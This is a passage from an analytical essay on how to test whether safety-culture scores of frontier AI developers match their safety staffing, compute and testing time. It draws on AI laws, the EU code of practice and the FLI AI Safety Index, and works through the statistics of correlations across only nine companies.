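New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires safety frameworks, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It doesn't require figures for safety staff, safety compute or testing time either. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the auditors check whether a developer has kept to its own framework, they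 will look at staffing or testing time only where the framework mentions them, which gives developers a reason to leave both out.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of these documents to cover all three subjects: resources, testing time and risk culture. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks a company's management to make sure that the people responsible for severe risks have the resources they need, including staff, money, information and computing power, but it sets no minimum for any of these. For testing, it asks companies to give evaluation teams enough compute and staff, and suggests giving them 20 working days for most evaluations.

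Of these rules, the code's measure on risk culture comes closest to a culture score. Under it, companies are meant to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples of signs of one include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. A company that ran such a survey every year would have most of what it needs for a safety climate score, and the resource measure would give it a reason to keep the matching figures on staff and compute.

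Outsiders would probably see neither. Companies that sign the code send their full safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office and publish summaries at most. Meta refused to sign. The AI Office could ask signatories for safety headcount, compute and testing dates under a single set of definitions, which no journalist or outside evaluator can do.

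## What a correlation could show with so few developers

Even with full access to every leading AI developer, an assessor could compare only about nine companies. If the true correlation between culture scores and safety resources were 0.5, which is stronger than most links found in factories and power plants, a study of nine developers would probably fail to detect it. Errors in the figures would weaken the observed correlation, and differences in the developers' size or wealth could produce a correlation unrelated to culture.

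### How errors weaken a correlation

Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not measurement error. Random errors widen the spread of a set of figures, but they don't make two sets of figures rise and fall together, so they dilute whatever relation exists. The formula for this dilution, called attenuation, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the resource measure).

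Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, the culture score has a reliability of 0.8 and the resource figures have a reliability of 0.4. The observed correlation would then be, on average,

0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.28.

The true correlation, when squared, accounts for 25% of the variation between developers, while the observed correlation accounts for only 8%. Both reliabilities are assumptions. A survey of many employees could plausibly reach 0.8, but outsiders' staffing figures should be given a much lower value, because published estimates of OpenAI's safety staff range from 15 to 200.

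An analyst who knows the reliabilities can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by 0.57. This widens the margin of error by the same factor, so the correction adds no information.

The formula assumes that the errors are random, but for AI developers they may not be. Outsiders can find more of the safety staff at a developer that publishes a lot, and the same openness may earn it a better grade. Such errors raise the staff count and the grade together, so the observed correlation could be higher than the true one.

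### Nine pairs of numbers

Researchers usually call a correlation statistically significant if one at least that large, in either direction, would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real relation. Power is the chance of getting a significant result when the relation is real. To calculate it, one first converts the correlation *r* to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(n − 3) for *n* developers. The number needed for 80% power is then about 3 + (2.8 ÷ z)². The table applies this to a true correlation of 0.5.

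| Reliability of the score and the resource figures | Correlation to detect | Developers needed for 80% power | Power with nine developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both perfect | 0.50 | 29 | 27% |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.40 | 47 | 18% |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.28 | 96 | 11% |

There are far fewer than 29 frontier developers, let alone 96. Better data would help, but even with perfect data on nine companies, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about three times in four.

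With nine developers, a correlation must exceed 0.67 to be statistically significant. If the expected correlation is only 0.28, any significant positive result will be more than twice that size. This exaggerated result would probably also get more attention than a study that found nothing.

An observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.87, so it would be compatible with a strong link, no link or a weak link in the wrong direction.

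One unusual company could also produce the whole correlation. If scores and safety shares are uncorrelated across eight developers, adding a ninth that is three standard deviations below their average on both raises the correlation to 0.5. xAI, with its reported two or three safety staff, could easily be that ninth company. An analyst should therefore recalculate the correlation nine times, leaving out a different developer each time, and publish the range.

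A study of nine developers can still provide some evidence about whether a culture score is sound. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the score is sound, with an expected correlation of 0.28, or that it is unrelated to resources, with an expected correlation of zero. An observed correlation of 0.5 is about twice as likely if the score is sound, so it should raise the assessor's confidence in the score from 50% to 67%. An observed correlation of zero should lower it only to 44%, so failing to find the predicted link is very weak evidence against the score.

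### The AI Safety Index as a substitute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 is a tempting substitute for a culture score because it scores nine developers on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table compares it with the previous edition, from December 2025. It also shows which companies answered the institute's survey and how many of each company's technical safety papers from 2023 to May 2026 the institute listed.

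| Developer | December 2025 score | July 2026 score | Answered the survey in December / July | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes / yes | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes / yes | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes / yes | 40 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | No / yes | 9 |
| Z.ai (China) | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes / yes | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.98 | 0.87 | No / no | 4 |
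| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | Yes / no | 0 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 1.02 | 0.47 | No / no | 0 |
| Mistral (France) | Not graded | 0.33 | Not graded / no | 0 |

The index scores products and policies as well as culture, with indicators such as models' results on safety benchmarks, the watermarking of AI output and sales to armed forces, so its overall score is not a culture score. Reporting culture is one of four indicators in its domain, and the overall score is the average of six domains. If the experts weighted those four indicators equally, reporting culture would make up about 4% of the overall score.

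A bigger problem for testing the three predictions is that the experts saw evidence about some of the same resources:

- **Staff.** The grading sheets list each company's safety teams under the heading "culture". Z.ai and Alibaba got slightly higher grades for having dedicated safety teams, and the institute told xAI to build a substantial one. The survey asked for the number of technical safety staff, but Z.ai was the only company to give one ("10+").
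- **Testing time.** One indicator covers outside testing before release, including how long testers had access. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that their longest access period was between two and three weeks. The December edition also told xAI to allow more testing before release than it had for its Grok 4 model.
- **Compute.** The experts saw very little on this. Meta's safety framework promises enough computing resources for managing risk, but nobody supplied a safety compute share.

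A correlation between the index and either safety staffing or testing time would be partly circular, because the index already takes some account of both. Safety compute overlaps least with the index, so it is the best of the three for comparison, but it also has the least data.

Across the nine developers, the number of safety papers correlates 0.95 with the July score. But the experts had the paper counts on their grading sheets, so the correlation is partly circular. Safety researchers write most of these papers, so comparing the index with safety headcount would have some of the same circularity.

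Nobody outside the institute can remove a single indicator from the index, because the experts graded whole domains and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. An outsider can drop risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety, the three domains in which most of this evidence appears. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still rank first, second and third on the remaining domains, and the bottom three companies are also unchanged.

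The overlap may therefore have little effect on the ranking. Some other factor may also affect the scores in every domain, and openness is a good candidate. In each edition, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Between the two editions, Meta started answering and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh.

The survey can't explain all of this. The margin for fifth place was only 0.02 points in December and 0.01 in July. Meta had also published a fuller safety framework, and xAI had drawn criticism after its chatbot produced sexualised images of minors. But answering the survey is one of the indicators, and a company's answers give the experts more to reward. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

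The index also separates developers less finely than its two decimal places suggest. For the eight companies in both editions, the December and July scores correlate 0.96, mostly because of the gap between the top three and the rest. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.14. Some of the movement among those five may reflect real changes over six months, but their order in any one edition is a poor guide to lasting differences in culture.

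For many purposes, the index sorts developers into two groups. If we label the three leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) 1 and the other six developers 0, the labels correlate 0.92 with the July score. Anything those three have more of than the other six will correlate strongly with the index, whether or not it is related to safety.

### Four developers and 24 possible orders

Olson's staff count covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Four companies can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. If safety headcount share had nothing to do with culture, the companies' rankings on headcount share and culture score would still match exactly by chance one time in 24, or about 4% of the time.

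Even a perfect match between two rankings of four companies would only just be significant in a one-sided test, which counts only matches in the predicted direction. In a two-sided test, which also counts a perfectly reversed order, a result this extreme would happen by chance one time in 12. If one pair of neighbouring companies swapped places, a match at least that good would happen by chance one time in six.

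Even this test isn't possible yet, because Mentat's summary of the column mentions separate figures only for OpenAI and xAI. With just two companies, the two rankings would match half the time by chance.

### Size, revenue, capability and regulation

A confounder is something that affects both the culture score and the resources, and so distorts the relation between them. If an analyst can measure a confounder, the usual remedy is a partial correlation, which estimates what the correlation would be among companies that are alike in that respect. Suppose culture scores correlate 0.6 with safety headcount share, and both correlate 0.7 with revenue. The partial correlation is

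(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.22.

Most of the apparent link would then have come from revenue. But each adjustment uses up some of the data, and there are at least four confounders to adjust for. With nine developers, a partial correlation must exceed 0.71 to be significant after adjusting for one confounder, and 0.88 after adjusting for four.

Company size could hide a real correlation between safety culture scores and the share of staff who work on safety. Developers need a certain number of people to test a model for dangerous abilities, however many other staff they have. A team of 40 is 4% of a company of 1,000 but 1% of a company of 4,000. If large companies are also more likely to have formal policies that raise their scores, size will push the score up and the share down.

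Size also changes quickly. Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, relayed a report that OpenAI was expanding to fend off Anthropic and Google. An assessor should count every developer's staff on the same date, because one developer's March figure and another's December figure could differ for reasons unrelated to safety.

Revenue pays for safety staff and helps keep employees content, and it also pays for people who serve customers. Dividing safety staff by research staff leaves out most of these people, but a careless count could include engineers who work with customers among the research staff. Epoch AI found that the recent growth in advertised sales jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI was mostly in technical roles that help clients use AI.

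Model capability could raise both testing time and the index score. A model that can find serious flaws in software needs more testing than one that can't. It also gives experts more to grade, because its developer has more dangerous abilities to evaluate and more safeguards to describe. The companies in the index were chosen largely by their models' rank on a public leaderboard, but their models still differ a good deal in capability. DeepSeek, for example, stayed in the index although it had no model in the top ten at the time.

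China requires security assessments before some AI services launch, so the law may account for part of a Chinese developer's testing time. According to the Future of Life Institute, the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment. Strict regulation doesn't guarantee a high score, since Mistral, based in the EU, came last. An analyst could limit the comparison to the five developers with American owners, but a correlation among five companies must exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant.

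Adjusting for everything would also be a mistake because an adjustment can remove part of the effect the analyst is looking for, as with routine work in the factory study. With so few companies, analysts would do better to choose one or two confounders in advance and look for a design that removes the others.

### Comparing teams within a company

An assessor could survey each research and product team and compare its safety culture score with the share of its compute that goes to safety tests, or with the number of days it tests a new checkpoint before other staff may use it. There are many more teams than developers. Teams at the same developer also share its revenue, regulators and chief executive, so none of these can explain differences between the teams.

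If five developers each supply 20 teams, the analyst subtracts each developer's average from its teams' figures, which removes everything that a developer's teams have in common. This uses up four more cases than an ordinary correlation does, so the 100 teams are as good as 96 separate ones, the number needed to detect a correlation of 0.28.

The disadvantage is that a team's score rests on fewer people than a company's. If *k* people answer, and a fraction *c* of the variance in individual answers comes from real differences between teams, then

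reliability of the average = kc ÷ (1 + (k − 1)c).

With *c* at 0.1, a score averaged over 46 people, the number per site in the nuclear study, has a reliability of 0.84. A score averaged over eight people has a reliability of 0.47, well below the 0.8 assumed earlier. If the reliability of the resource figures stayed at 0.4, the observed correlation would fall to 0.22 and the study would need about 165 teams. But an assessor working inside a company should have better resource figures. If those figures came from internal logs with a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation would be 0.31 and about 81 teams would be enough.

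A study of teams would mostly test the part of the theory about supervisors, not top managers. Within every developer, teams with higher scores could have longer testing periods, even if the developer with the highest average score had the shortest periods. The pattern within developers would support the survey as a measure of team climate, but it would not settle whether scores can be used to compare developers.

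### Following the same company over time

A second way to remove confounders is to compare a company with itself. The assessor correlates the change in its culture score from one year to the next with the change in its safety compute share. The company's nationality and legal structure rarely change in that time, so they can't explain a fall in both.

Changes are harder to measure than levels because each one contains the errors from two measurements. If a score has a reliability of 0.8 in each year and the two years' scores correlate 0.7, the reliability of the change is

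(0.8 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.33.

About two thirds of the variance in the changes would then be error. This problem is severe in the two editions of the index. The scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the developers with the most data on safety resources, changed by only 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07. OpenAI's drop of 0.03 still lowered its letter grade from C+ to C. The institute had also added two indicators and changed some of its experts, so even the larger movements at xAI and DeepSeek may partly reflect changes in grading.

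Frequent measurement helps less than one might expect. Suppose an assessor has 20 quarterly figures for a developer's culture score and its safety compute share, and each series correlates 0.8 with its own value in the previous quarter. The 20 quarters then contain about as much information as

20 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (1 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 4

independent ones. Two series that both drift upwards for five years will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

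The records also have to cover the same years for every developer. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, the publications start in 2016 for OpenAI, 2021 for Anthropic and 2023 for Google DeepMind. OpenAI's trend over nine years can't fairly be compared with Google DeepMind's over two or three.

Tracking a developer over time is most useful around events it didn't choose, such as a rival's launch or a sudden chip shortage. An assessor could record the planned testing time before each event and the actual testing time afterwards. If developers with higher scores cut their testing time less, their usual wealth or size would poorly explain the difference. Each developer might face several such events in a year, though events at the same company are not fully independent.

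### Writing the predictions down first

Registering a prediction means publishing it, along with the method for testing it, before anyone sees the data. This stops an analyst from choosing the method that gives the answer they like best, but it doesn't increase the number of developers or remove confounders.

With three definitions of safety staff, two definitions of total staff and two versions of the culture score, an analyst can calculate 12 correlations. If the 12 were independent and there was no real link, the chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. In practice they would share much of the same data, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

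Registration also makes a one-sided test legitimate, since the analyst has committed to a direction. With nine developers, that lowers the correlation needed for significance from 0.67 to 0.58. The analyst must then report a strong negative correlation as a failed prediction rather than a discovery.

A good registration would include something that a sound score should not correlate with, like social class for Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety test. For a culture score, this might be the size of a developer's communications staff. If the score correlated as strongly with that as with safety compute, it would probably be measuring how well developers present themselves. The registration should also set a minimum standard for data quality, because an analyst who can drop "unreliable" developers after seeing the results can produce almost any correlation from nine companies.

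The designs can be combined. A registered study that followed 100 teams at five developers for two years would be much more informative than any comparison of nine company averages. All five developers would have to open their records to the same assessor under the same definitions, and none has offered to do so.

### Reading a match or a mismatch

Until such a study exists, people will mostly have to interpret one developer at a time. The table lists the possible combinations of a culture score and a resource measure. For each combination, it gives competing explanations and an observation that would help to choose between them. The cutoffs for "high" and "low" should be fixed before the data arrive.

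| Score | Resources | If the score is right | If the score is misleading | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Leaders put safety first and pay for it | The company is rich, and contented staff answer generously | Whether the safety share holds up when money or chips run short |
| High | Low | Safety work is spread across teams that the count missed | The score reflects polished documents or frightened staff | A count of safety hours in every team, and interviews with people who have left |
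| Low | High | A law or an accident forced the company to spend | Staff have high standards and grade their employer harshly | Whether the spending came first, and how staff rate a fictional company |
| Low | Low | Leaders give safety a low priority | The developer is secretive, or its models need less testing | Confidential figures, compared with those of developers with similar models |

The fictional company in the third row is a check for harsh grading. Staff at every developer read the same short description of an invented firm and rate its safety culture with the same questions they answer about their own. If one developer's staff give the invented firm unusually low marks, their low marks for their own employer deserve less weight. This matters because safety researchers are trained to notice problems, so a developer that hires many of them may have staff who grade more harshly.

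The two mismatched rows are more useful than the others for improving the score, because in each of them the score, the resource figure or the theory must be wrong. Matches are reassuring but ambiguous, since a developer with a mediocre culture could stay in the first row for years if it never ran short of money.

A developer can be in different rows for different resources. If the AI Safety Index were used as the score, despite its faults, xAI would be in the bottom row for staffing. That adds little, because the experts had already marked xAI down for having no meaningful safety team. Anthropic has the highest score, but the 6% of its research compute that goes to safety can't be called high or low until another developer publishes a comparable figure.

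Anthropic would be in the second row for testing time if one counted only outside testing, and perhaps in the first row if one also counted its own testing.
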